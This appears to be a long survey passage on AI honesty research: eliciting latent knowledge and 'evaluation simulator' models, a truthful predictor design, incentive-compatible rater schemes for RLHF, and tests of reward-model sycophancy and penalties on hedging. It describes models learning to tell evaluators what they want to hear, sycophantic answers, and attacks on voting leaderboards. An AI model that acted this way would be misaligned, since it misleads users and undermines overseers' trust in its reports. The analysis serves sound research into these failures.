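Even if the known-reward assumption held throughout training, ELK would still require honesty that persists once the rewards stop, and scoring rules don't provide that. A scoring rule rewards each report from a forecaster whose goals are already fixed. Friedl and colleagues compare this to a sealed-bid auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. Bidders do best to bid what the object is worth to them, but only because the auctioneer actually hands it over. A chatbot that answers a user after training receives no reward for the answer.

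### When the model can learn the evaluator's mistakes

Friedl and colleagues illustrate their two theorems with a model that learns to label code as correct or incorrect. A human engineer checks each piece of code, and the model gets a reward of 1 if its label matches the engineer's verdict and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the engineer approves 90% of the snippets that contain a certain timing bug, and the model can recognise the bug. On these snippets the model averages a reward of 0.9 for saying "correct" and 0.1 for honestly saying "incorrect". This is a learnable mistake because, given what the model can see, the engineer's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. If the engineer missed the bug only 40% of the time, the honest answer would average 0.6 and the mistake wouldn't count as learnable.

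The theorem is that if training includes any learnable mistakes, every fully capable model is an evaluation simulator. A model is fully capable if it earns the highest possible average reward, which requires it to always give the engineer's most likely verdict. By Richens and Everitt's theorem, such a model has also learned when that verdict is wrong.

The word "every" therefore applies only to models at the exact maximum. If one training snippet in a hundred has the timing bug, an honest model that is otherwise perfect averages 0.008 less than the evaluation simulator. Real training rarely reaches the exact maximum, and the theorem doesn't cover a model that stops 0.008 short. But each snippet with the bug still pushes the model away from honesty.

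### When the evaluator makes no mistakes in training

Developers could leave out the timing bugs and train only on code that the engineer assesses accurately. That would remove the reward for lying, but also the only cases that would distinguish an honest model from an evaluation simulator.

| Code | Engineer's verdict | Honest model | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works (in training) | Correct | Correct | Correct |
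| Obvious bug (in training) | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Subtle bug (only after training) | Correct | Incorrect | Correct |

A model that aims to state the truth and one that aims to match the engineer both earn full reward on every training snippet. A million more snippets of the same kinds would not distinguish between them. Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method that is indifferent between equally capable models may produce an evaluation simulator if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere.

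A proper scoring rule doesn't remove the ambiguity. Throughout training, the chance that the code is correct equals the chance that the engineer will call it correct, so a model that states probabilities instead of verdicts gets the same score for reporting either one.

Developers can add harder cases to the training data. In one of ARC's proposals, a skilled operator steals the diamond herself, tapes up the photo and labels the result "gone". With code, an expert could plant bugs that the engineer would miss. Training would then penalise a model that simulates the engineer. ARC objects that the model could simulate the expert instead. It would then differ from an honest model only on bugs that the expert couldn't have devised, which are fewer but include the ones people are least able to catch.

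### "May" is weaker than "will"

If training contains mistakes that a model can learn, every fully capable model is dishonest. Otherwise, the theorem shows only that training may produce a dishonest model, and the same reasoning shows that it may produce an honest one. The theorem doesn't give a probability for either outcome, so the risk of dishonesty could be one in a million or close to 100%.

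The theorem depends heavily on its indifference condition. Friedl and colleagues call a method indifferent between two models if it may output either "for all the developers know", so the condition is partly about the developers' knowledge. This definition brings the theorem close to restating its premise, because developers who can't rule out any fully capable model can't rule out a dishonest one. Beyond this premise, the proof shows that a dishonest model with full reward always exists in this situation.

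The theorem doesn't cover training methods that developers have good reason to think favour honest models. The paper's abstract omits this exception and concludes that no training strategy based only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest model. Training a large neural network surely favours some of the models that fit the data over others, and the dispute is about which ones.

### Pretraining and simplicity

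One reply is that a pretrained model already has a concept of working code before the engineer gives any feedback, so it may treat the engineer's verdicts as evidence about that concept. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments from 2023 in which strong models trained on a weaker model's labels corrected some of its errors. They corrected more after training on unlabelled text related to the task, as one would expect if familiarity with the right concept helps. But they also copied some of the errors. Pretraining also prepares a model to simulate the engineer, because predicting human text requires predicting what engineers write in code reviews.

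Another reply is that training may favour honesty because it is simpler. Harris and colleagues point to studies from 2019 in which neural networks fitted simple functions before complicated ones. Honesty looks simpler in the vault example because the AI has already worked out where the diamond is and only has to report it. An AI that simulates a person's answer also has to work out what that person would infer from the camera.

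In reply, ARC imagines an AI that represents the vault atom by atom. To translate its conclusions, the reporting part would need a definition of "diamond" in terms of atoms, which might be more complicated than a model of a person watching a screen. A penalty on complexity would then favour the simulator. Friedl and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the model and its developers describe the world with the same variables. Some dishonest rules, such as "agree with the user", are also shorter than almost any account of the truth. The studies of simplicity didn't compare honest models with evaluation simulators, so they don't show which is simpler for a network to learn.

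Harris and colleagues try to make training favour honesty by describing the evaluator in each training prompt, then describing a better evaluator after training. In their test, Qwen 2.5 7B judged whether a user's one-digit addition was right. When the sum was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for saying so and s for agreeing, where s varied between 0.5 and 1.5 and the prompt described how suggestible the evaluator was. When the prompt after training described an evaluator who wasn't suggestible at all, the model approved 21.6% of wrong sums on average, against 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. In three of the nine runs, training did not overcome the original model's sycophancy.

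This problem is easier than eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Whenever s was below 1, correcting the user received more reward than agreeing, so training favoured honesty under the stricter evaluators. The researchers also had to know how the evaluator erred in order to describe it.

### Looking inside the model

The theorems concern feedback on a model's answers. Developers who can also read the model's internal activity have more evidence, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using it for feedback.

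Some experiments have found knowledge in models' internal activity that their answers didn't show. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes work by Alex Mallen and Nora Belrose with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. The probes recovered correct answers even when the model's output was wrong. *MechELK* (2026), which combines several ways of locating and testing internal representations, reports finding latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the output was incorrect or evasive. Before relying on such a method, developers would want to know how often it detects knowledge that the model doesn't have.

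Probes can have the same ambiguity as the training they are meant to check. If developers fit a probe to code that an engineer judged correctly, "this code works" and "the engineer would approve this code" have the same labels. A capable model may represent both, and the probe could detect either. *Two challenges for ELK* raises the general difficulty of distinguishing a model's beliefs from its other representations. Some researchers fit probes without labels, which avoids copying an evaluator's mistakes, but they must still show that the signal they found is a belief.

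In one direct comparison, the best methods for uncovering what a model was hiding did not need access to its internals. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to act on a fact, such as the user being female, while denying that they knew it. In every setting, the most effective techniques involved writing the start of the model's reply and letting the model continue. So a model's text can reveal more than its answer to a direct question. But the researchers had planted these secrets and could recognise them in the output. A bug that no engineer can recognise, even when told about it, would be a much harder test.

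### The disinterested predictor

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that imitating people teaches a model human drives, and that rewarding approval teaches it to influence its evaluators. They propose changing what the model learns from. Their alternative, part of a design called Scientist AI, is a predictor that only assigns probabilities to statements.

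The developers would first rewrite the training data so that every record is true. For example, they would put "The Flat Earth Society FAQ stated in 2025" before a claim from a flat-earth website, making the record true whatever the shape of the Earth. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements would appear as plain facts. When the data contain "someone said X", the predictor would have to assign a probability to "X is true" as a possible explanation.

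With code, the probability that the engineer approves a snippet can differ from the probability that the snippet works. Suppose half of all snippets work and the rest contain a subtle bug, and that the engineer approves all the working ones and 60% of the others. The chance that the engineer approves a new snippet is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, and the chance that an approved snippet works is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. If the predictor has also learned that an approved snippet caused a crash that only the bug could cause, it should assign zero probability to that snippet working, and it should give that answer when asked a question in the form "X is true".

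The predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a broad set of starting assumptions and a fixed dataset. Training must never favour a predictor because of what its answers would cause in the world, which rules out the incentive to misreport in Hudson's hospital example. A separate filter withholds any prediction if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm too much.

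### What the guarantee covers

For honesty, Bengio and colleagues prove that a predictor's unwarranted confidence becomes vanishingly rare as training continues. An example is being more than 95% sure of something to which the posterior gives less than 90%. The proof is short because it assumes that the predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people will ask. The posterior can be wrong if the data are poor, so "honest" here means faithful to the evidence.

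For safety, they prove a bound that holds at every step of training:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

A predictor is dangerous if its answers, even after filtering, would raise the odds of the specified harm above a set limit. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with about the same training loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most their product, one in a million. Nobody can compute either number directly in practice.

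Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their illustration, a chatbot damages the mental health of 100 users, which requires 10,000 wrong safety judgements. If each had an independent 1% chance, all of them would occur with probability 10 to the power of −20,000. They say that the theorem doesn't assume independence. This matters because an evaluation simulator, a predictor that follows the single rule "report what people would judge safe", makes an error everywhere that people miss the danger. If training on human text favours that rule, C could be very large.

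Two further assumptions are meant to prevent this. One is that facts explain the data better than a record of who said what, because a single fact can account for statements by many people. The other is that "X is true" keeps its ordinary meaning on questions far from any verified example. Bengio and colleagues present both as premises that still need testing. They also specify what the rewriting of the data must achieve but don't give a finished algorithm for it. In addition, the predictor can't start from an existing language model.

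### Where the two papers disagree

Friedl and colleagues state that their results also apply to systems without goals, such as Scientist AI, citing a 2025 paper on its design. The two 2026 papers share an author, Francis Rhys Ward, and disagree less than that statement suggests. Bengio and colleagues describe ELK as "only partially mitigated" and argue that their safety guarantee doesn't need a full solution.

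They do agree that a predictor can be an evaluation simulator without having goals. It only has to treat "this code is correct" as meaning "a careful reviewer would certify this code". Developers include a record in the training data as a plain fact only if they can verify it, so both readings fit every such record. If nothing else distinguishes the readings, the impossibility theorem applies.

Bengio and colleagues imply that training would favour honest answers, because their objective has a single best predictor, the posterior, even on questions nobody can check. But developers can't look up the posterior for those questions, so training has to approach it indirectly, by penalising probabilities that are inconsistent with one another or that explain the data badly. These penalties do give honest answers an advantage, since facts don't contradict one another the way reviewers do. The size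 of that advantage is an empirical question, and the paper reports no experiments.

The disagreement is clearest for the snippet with the subtle bug, which an evaluation simulator confidently labels correct. In a talk, Bengio (2025, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*) accepted that the predictor might have information about such a bug and not report it, but argued that at worst it would output "unknown", and that people could trust it whenever it was confident. That might be enough for safety, because a cautious operator can treat "unknown" as a no.

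That assurance depends on the words keeping their meaning. When asked what might prove hardest, Bengio said the meaning of these unobserved statements might drift during training, and he couldn't completely rule it out. If "is true" came to mean something closer to "careful people would accept", the predictor would be confidently wrong about the subtle bug, and the operator couldn't tell from its confidence that anything was wrong.

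## Do raters have reason to report their preferences truthfully?

A reward model can learn only from what raters choose to report. A rater who earns a flat fee and never uses the finished model gains nothing by misreporting. But some raters care how the model will behave and can sometimes get a model they like better by misreporting their preferences.

### How exaggeration pays

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two raters, one who cares only about detail and one who cares only about warmth. The model can give answer A, which has 0.5 points of detail and 0.5 of warmth, or answer B, which has 0.75 of detail and no warmth. The developers choose the answer with the higher average reward.

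If both raters are honest, A averages 0.5 and B averages 0.375, so the developers choose A. If the first rater instead claims to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, their reported reward for A falls to 0, A's average falls to 0.25, and the developers choose B. The first rater then gets 0.75 instead of 0.5, and the second gets 0 instead of 0.5.

In the worst case, one rater who misreports can eliminate nearly all of the group's reward. Suppose nine raters value answer A at 1 each and B at nothing, while a tenth values A at nothing and B at 0.01. B also rhymes, but no rater values that. If the tenth rater claims to value the rhymes at slightly more than 9, the developers choose B, and the raters' total real reward falls from 9 to 0.01. This works only because the developers let one rater claim a preference nine times as strong as anyone else's.

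### When strength doesn't count

Raters usually compare answers instead of stating numbers, which limits what they can exaggerate. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's comparisons. They assume that preferences are weighted sums of known features and that users will ask the same kinds of questions as in training. Under these assumptions, the trained model gives each rater the same average reward as a system that picks a random rater for each question and follows that rater's choice. If honest raters always choose the answer they prefer, a false vote only makes the model less likely to give the rater's preferred answer, so honesty is a dominant strategy.

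The result reverses if raters choose randomly, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula. A rater who exaggerates a reward gap of 0.5 to 1 then picks the better answer 73% of the time instead of 62%. Exaggerating more always helps the rater more, so there is no best report.

The two results use different definitions of an honest choice. Someone who always picks the slightly better answer is honest in the everyday sense, but the formula treats such consistency as a strong preference. A careful rater and a strategic one can therefore produce the same data.

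The dominance result also applies only if the model gives each answer about as often as raters chose it, as in the muscle example at β = 1. Raters may gain more from misreporting if developers push the model towards the top-scoring answer. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes work by Siththaranjan and colleagues, who found that RLHF can implicitly rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that gives an answer a point for every rival it beats on each ballot. Under this rule, a rater who likes A best and B second can help A by claiming to prefer a poor answer, C, to B.

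### Taking the median

Kleine Buening and colleagues call a training method strategyproof if no rater can do better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. They prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k raters achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total reward in the worst case. Their proof uses a result from voting theory that, with three or more possible winners, a voting rule that nobody can game and that uses no randomness must always follow the same voter. Suppose ten raters each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them and nothing to the others, and all ten value a compromise at 0.99. Following one rater gives a total of 1, about a tenth of the 9.9 that the compromise gives.

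To avoid this result, they assume that developers can set each feature of the model's behaviour independently, for example making it warmer without changing how detailed it is. The two-rater example breaks this assumption because it offers only two fixed combinations. Their method estimates how much weight each rater puts on each feature, then takes the median for each feature. If the median weight on warmth is positive, the model becomes as warm as possible, and if it is negative, as cold as possible.

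Suppose five raters have weights of −2, −1, 0.5, 1 and 3 on warmth. The table shows what happens when the rater with a weight of −1 changes their report.

| Reported weight | Average of all five | Median of all five |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (honest) | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| −100 | −19.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 20.5 | 1 |

If reports are averaged, this rater can make the model cold by exaggerating. Exaggeration doesn't change the median, though, and lying about the direction can only move the median away from what the rater wants. Honesty is therefore an exactly dominant strategy under the median if raters state their weights directly.

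### When developers have to estimate the weights

The guarantee weakens when developers have to infer the weights from comparisons. A rater might put a weight of 0.2 on warmth. If two answers differ only by one unit of warmth, this rater picks the warmer one 55% of the time. In 100 such comparisons, the rater has about a one-in-seven chance of picking the colder answer more often, which would make the estimated weight negative. If this rater's weight is the median, the model then becomes cold. The rater can avoid this risk by always picking the warmer answer, and so can benefit from exaggerating.

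Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

gain from misreporting ≤ C × κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

Here n is the number of comparisons per rater, d is the number of features, and C is a constant. The coverage term κ is larger when a rater's comparisons provide little evidence about some of the ways the model could behave. With 100 times as many comparisons and the same coverage, the bound falls to a tenth of its size. It may still be too loose to be useful, because C includes a factor that grows exponentially with the largest possible reward. This factor is about 150 when the largest possible reward is 5, according to the formula in the paper's appendix.

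This is the clearest formal case in which having to infer a reward weakens a dominance result. The raters' goals and the median rule stay the same, and honesty becomes approximately instead of exactly dominant only because preferences have to be estimated from choices. But here the developers are inferring the raters' rewards, whereas a language model in training has to learn what its graders reward, so the bound doesn't measure how honest the trained model will be.

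The remaining exaggeration does little harm. A rater still has no reason to lie about the direction of a preference, and overstating its strength makes an estimate with the wrong sign less likely. The paper proves the same bound on lost quality for raters who exaggerate in this way as for honest ones:

shortfall in average reward ≤ C × √(d × log(k/δ) / k) + C × k × κ* × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

The coverage term κ* concerns only the best policy. The second part of the bound comes from estimation error and grows with the number of raters. If there are ten times as many raters, each must provide about 100 times as many comparisons to keep this part roughly constant.

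The first part is the loss from using the median instead of the average, which the paper underestimates. Its estimate relies on a lemma that the median and average converge as the number of raters grows, but this is true only if the population's median equals its average. Suppose 70% of raters have a weight of −0.1 on warmth and 30% have a weight of 1. The average is 0.23, but with many raters the median stays at −0.1, so the model becomes cold even though warmth would give a higher average reward. The paper states the lemma for any distribution without heavy tails, but it is false for this one.

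### Charging for influence

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) keeps total reward as the goal and uses payments to encourage honesty. It considers groups, such as hospitals in the same city, that share one fine-tuned model. Each group reports its size and a reward model, and the provider maximises total reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

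One paper proves that, without payments, honest reporting is usually not a group's best strategy. If a group gives every answer some value, but values some more than others, it can always gain by understating the value of its least favourite answer. This makes the model more likely to give the answers the group prefers.

Under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments, each group pays the amount by which its report lowers the total value to everyone else, compared with the model the provider would have trained without that group. A group that misreports never gains more than the extra it has to pay, so truthful reporting is a dominant strategy.

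The next table shows these payments for the first rater in the two-rater example. Without that rater, the developers would choose A, which is worth 0.5 to the second rater.

| First rater's report | Answer chosen | First rater's reward | Second rater's reward | Payment | First rater's reward after payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Claims to dislike warmth | B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

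Payments also make honesty only approximately dominant when the provider works from noisy versions of the reported rewards. If the noisy rewards are off by at most ε, a group of w users can gain at most 2wε by misreporting its preferences. For 100 users and an error of 0.01, the gain is at most 2 points out of a possible 100.

Sun and colleagues tested the payments with Llama 2 7B and two simulated groups, one that valued harmlessness and one that valued humour. Without payments, a group could get a model it liked better by overstating its size or its disagreement with the other group. With payments, a group did best by reporting honestly, of the reports the researchers tried. They ran a similar test with summaries. Reward models stood in for the groups, so the tests support the calculation but provide no evidence about how people behave.

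Calculating the payments exactly takes an extra training run for each group. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. Using saved intermediate models weakens the guarantee of honesty, and stopping the extra runs early can make payments negative. Charging for influence also makes more sense for hospitals buying a model than for crowdworkers, who expect to be paid. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because they think payments are often impractical.

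### Raters who don't try

Even a rater who doesn't care how the model behaves may prefer not to read two long answers carefully. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan model raters who choose both how much effort to make and whether to report honestly. Their work, so far a research plan, defines three incentive properties and proposes a scheme, Acyclic Peer Agreement, that they "hope to prove" can satisfy all three.

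*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026) pays raters when their comparisons match those of their peers. This rewards honesty if each honest comparison is more likely than not to match a peer's, given everything the rater knows. The doubters in the medical-advice example, who expected others to agree only 40% of the time, would not meet a similar condition. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) point out that the usual guarantees have another weakness because they assume that raters value every extra point equally. A bonus for reaching a target score breaks this assumption. They design a scheme for two-option reports that works without the assumption.

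As models improve, it becomes harder to motivate raters to check their answers carefully, according to *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026). Suppose only one in 100 AI answers is wrong, and checking each answer takes effort the rater values at 10 cents. A bonus for catching errors would have to be at least $10 to make checking worthwhile, and would have to grow without limit as errors became rarer. The paper proposes hidden audit tasks. If one task in ten contained a planted error, a bonus of about $1 would be enough, but someone would need to know the right answers to those tasks.

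### Do raters game their ratings?

A lone rater in a large pool has little to gain from misreporting their preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues analyse choices by 2,387 annotators. If all of them rated every question and counted equally, one annotator could change how often the model gave a particular answer by at most 0.04 percentage points. An organised group, or one of a few hospitals sharing a model, would have a stronger motive to misreport.

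Existing studies show that manipulation is possible, but they don't show that it is common. In a simulated version of Chatbot Arena, *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that an attacker could change the rankings with roughly a thousand votes if the site had no defences. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) considers apathetic, adversarial and arbitrary votes, but only in a thought experiment with simulated bad votes.

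A lean in the ratings is not enough to show that raters are being strategic, because it can also have innocent causes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that raters often have no settled opinion and form one on the spot. In two datasets, they found that raters' inconsistency leaned in a particular direction instead of averaging out. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

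To test whether raters answer strategically, researchers could give them the same pairs of answers and tell some, chosen at random, that their ratings will train a model they will use, and the others that the ratings won't train any model. Strategic raters should give more one-sided ratings when they expect to affect the model, but so might raters who simply try harder. To separate strategy from effort, researchers could ask how strong each preference is and tell some raters that developers will use the average rating and others that they will use the median. Both groups would have the same reason to try hard, but exaggerating would generally shift the average much more than the median, so more extreme ratings in the first group would suggest strategy. It would also suggest strategy if raters voted for C over B when the votes train a model, but chose B when they could keep one of the two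 answers.

### Honest raters can be wrong

Honest raters can still favour a false answer because they believe it or like answers that agree with the user. In the example of the ten-per-cent brain myth, 70 out of 100 raters favoured the false answer.

Making ratings strategyproof can make the model's answers less truthful. Suppose those 70 raters like the myth only slightly and give repeating it a weight of 0.4, while the other 30 know it is false and give it −2. The average is −0.32, which favours the correction, but the median is 0.4, which favours the myth. Using the median stops a minority from exaggerating, but it also discards how strongly the better-informed raters honestly object.

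## Do reward models score true answers above false ones?

Raters' votes affect a language model only through the reward model, which may fit them poorly or acquire biases the raters didn't have. Researchers can test a reward model without training a policy by comparing its scores for a true answer and a false answer to the same question. Good reward models usually score the true answer higher, but they do much worse when the user already believes the false answer or when the true answer is hedged.

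### When the user is mistaken

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023), an early study from Anthropic, analysed about 15,000 comparisons from the company's helpfulness data. GPT-4 labelled how the two answers in each pair differed, and a statistical model estimated which differences predicted the rater's choice. Raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after the model controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

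The same study tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on common misconceptions. The model scored a well-written sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that also explained the mistake usually scored above the sycophantic answer, so the sycophantic answers had beaten bare corrections partly because they were fuller, not only because they agreed with the user. On the hardest misconceptions, though, even corrections with explanations lost almost half the time.

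Claude 2 is obsolete, and more recent studies use public reward models. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from sets such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA and added a mistaken user, who either suggested a wrong answer while admitting to being unsure or disputed the model's first answer and asked, "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The reward models then scored all 128 answers.

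These scores gave a positive reward tilt for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user disputed the first answer and was similar across question sets and reward model designs.

These figures count prompts, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one. The answers were also written for the test. A policy that knows the facts may rarely endorse the mistake on its own, and training can only amplify answers that the policy gives. The 30% to 40% is therefore not an estimate of the share of conversations that training would make worse.

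Their test of best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of N answers, was closer to actual use. The answers came from a different model that was not told to agree or disagree. The tilt still predicted whether selection would raise or lower agreement, so a tilt measured on one model's answers can carry over to another's.

They also found that a model was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts after reinforcement learning than before. This is a little surprising, since correction scored higher on average than agreement on most prompts. Perhaps the model agreed much more often on the minority of prompts where agreement scored higher, and already agreed so rarely on the rest that training could reduce it only slightly.

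Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, used a stricter test on five reward models. They kept only questions where a reward model already scored the right answer highest, then added a line in which the user suggested an answer. Without that line, the table's first column would be 0% and its second 100%.

| Reward model | Sides with a user who suggests a wrong answer | Sides with a user who suggests the right answer |
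|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (an older model) | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 24% | 96% |

Even the best of these models sided with a mistaken user on about a quarter of the questions it had otherwise got right. DeBERTa's figure probably overstates its sycophancy, because the model often dropped the right answer even when the user suggested it, so some of its changes look like instability.

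All five models favored mistaken users' answers more often on grade-school arithmetic than on PlausibleQA, a set of general questions with tempting wrong options. For Skywork Llama 8B, the rates were 51% and 12%. These reward models score an answer without first working through the calculation, so the user's suggestion may affect the score more in arithmetic, even though the correct answers are beyond dispute.

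### When the right answer is hedged

The five reward models also gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. Fein and colleagues wrote each answer in two versions, one beginning "The answer is" and one beginning "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". They argue that a good reward model should rank a plain right answer first, then a hedged right answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a plain wrong answer last.

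All five reward models mostly made the mistake of scoring a plain wrong answer above a hedged wrong one. They did so between 61% and 99% of the time, depending on the model and the question set. The only exception was AllenAI's model on PlausibleQA, which preferred the hedged version 63% of the time.

Hedging only the right answer also lowered accuracy, here the rate at which the right answer outscored a wrong one, by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The last two columns average the results over four question sets.

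| Reward model | Points of accuracy lost to the hedge | Hedged right answer beats plain wrong answer | The same, after the fix described below |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 | 40% | 49% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 30.6 | 28% | 60% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 23.1 | 53% | 74% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 22.6 | 52% | 75% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 27.1 | 46% | 72% |

The penalty for hedging hardly depended on whether the hedge was warranted. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, Skywork Llama 8B scored the plain version of the right answer above the hedged version 99.7% of the time when it could pick out the right answer, and 98.6% of the time when it couldn't. It also scored the plain version of wrong answers higher about 98% of the time. A policy could therefore raise its reward by dropping the hedge, whatever its chance of being right. Under a proper scoring rule, an unsure policy would instead lower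 its score, on average, by claiming certainty.

Fein and colleagues' fix needs no retraining. They fed a reward model pairs of answers that differed only in whether they hedged. They averaged the model's internal activity separately over the hedged and plain answers, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents hedging. They then removed the part of the activity along that direction before the model computed its score.

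Afterwards, hedged right answers did about as well as plain ones, and average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. The scores also began to reflect real doubt. On MMLU, Skywork Llama 8B now scored the plain version of the right answer above the hedged one 65% of the time when it could identify that answer, but only 34% of the time when it couldn't. The model apparently already had information about its own reliability, but a blanket preference for confidence had hidden it.

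The fix, which removes the confidence directions, worked less evenly when answers ended with a confidence label of low, medium or high. Fein and colleagues measured the correlation between the label a reward model preferred and whether the model could pick out the right answer. It was 0.35 for the best unmodified model and about zero for the worst. The fix raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork Qwen 8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork Llama 8B, whose label preferences were already somewhat informative. A weaker version of the fix avoided this damage, so developers would need questions with known answers to choose how strongly to apply it.

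The same method worked less well for agreement with the user. On reasoning tasks from BigBench, removing the direction for agreement cut the rate at which Skywork Qwen 8B sided with mistaken users from 37% to 16%. But on questions that the reward model got wrong and the user got right, its rate of siding with the user also fell, from 57% to 17%. The fix therefore removed useful deference too, since a user's opinion is often good evidence.

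Correcting one bias can also make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B against the reward model Skywork Llama 8B and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token. The answers got shorter, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open trivia questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the problem.

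In their control run, 600 steps of training against the same reward model without the length penalty left the policy's confidence and accuracy at their original levels, even though the reward model almost always preferred the plain version on MMLU. Perhaps the policy rarely hedged to begin with, which would leave little for training to remove. Either way, a strong bias in a reward model's scores isn't enough to predict a change in the policy.

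### Spotting factual errors

The tests described so far varied the user's opinion or the wording of the answer. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models can find factual errors in ordinary chatbot answers. It used 475 questions from real chats, each with one accurate answer and three that contained mistakes. A reward model passes a question if it gives the accurate answer the highest score, so guessing would pass 25% of the questions.

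The leading 2025 models listed scored between 67% and 87%. LMUnit, a 72-billion-parameter model built for evaluation, scored 87.2%, Skywork Llama 8B scored 84.6%, and Claude Opus 4, acting as a judge, scored 82.7%. Reward models can often distinguish accurate answers from inaccurate ones. But a model that scores 85% still gives a false answer the top score on about one question in seven, and best-of-N selection would return that answer.

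Some of the false answers came from models instructed to include subtle errors. One such answer, about the difference between Test and one-day cricket, included an invented "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting a six. The other false answers contained errors that models made without being told to. Reward models were least accurate when all the wrong answers in the set were of this second kind.

Malik and colleagues infer that reward models are good at detecting planted errors. A plausible reason is that a model asked to lie has to write something to which it would normally assign a low probability, and a reward model built from a similar language model will probably treat that text as unusual too. A natural mistake, by contrast, was likely text for the model that made it. Natural mistakes are the ones that matter in training, where the policy is optimized to score well. Since more than half of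 the set uses planted errors, the headline scores probably overstate reward models' ability somewhat.

The labeling method may further inflate the reward models' results. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was accurate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of the four. Malik and colleagues dropped the questions on which the two models disagreed, about 30% of the total. Some of those must have been badly posed, but others were presumably hard.

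The choice of training comparisons made a large difference. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same starting models on two collections of preference data. Tulu has 270,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4o, and Skywork has 80,000 comparisons selected from existing datasets. For every 7- or 8-billion-parameter starting model, the Tulu data gave factuality scores 8 to 13 points higher, while the Skywork data was better for staying on topic and for safety. The two collections also differ in size and in their questions, so the comparison doesn't show that GPT-4o is a more truthful rater than people.

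A later audit changed how to interpret the top scores. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) applied a method from educational testing to the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks. On a sound question, stronger models match the answer key more often than weaker ones, so if they match it less often, the key is probably wrong.

To measure this, they fitted each question with a curve for the chance that a model matches the key:

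P(match) = c + (d − c) × σ(a × (ability − b))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, c is the chance for very weak models, and d is the chance for very strong ones. They fitted the curve with d fixed at 1 and then at 0, and flagged the question if d = 0 fitted better.

In the factuality set, this flagged 37 of the 380 questions they analysed, or about 10%. Across all seven benchmarks, 81% of flagged questions had a wrong or debatable key, according to GPT-5.4, which they used to check the labels. If all 37 keys were wrong, a reward model that always picked the most accurate answer would score only about 90%. The best scores are therefore closer to what a fully accurate model would get than they look, and a score near 100% would suggest that a model was agreeing with wrong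 keys.

One reward model, Skywork Llama 8B, shows a sign of familiarity with the preference benchmarks. On flagged questions, it matched the suspect key 78% of the time, compared with 38% for other reward models. Its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it towards them. Land and Bikel say the responses alone can't distinguish these explanations. Either would mean that its 84.6% score partly reflects familiarity with the test.

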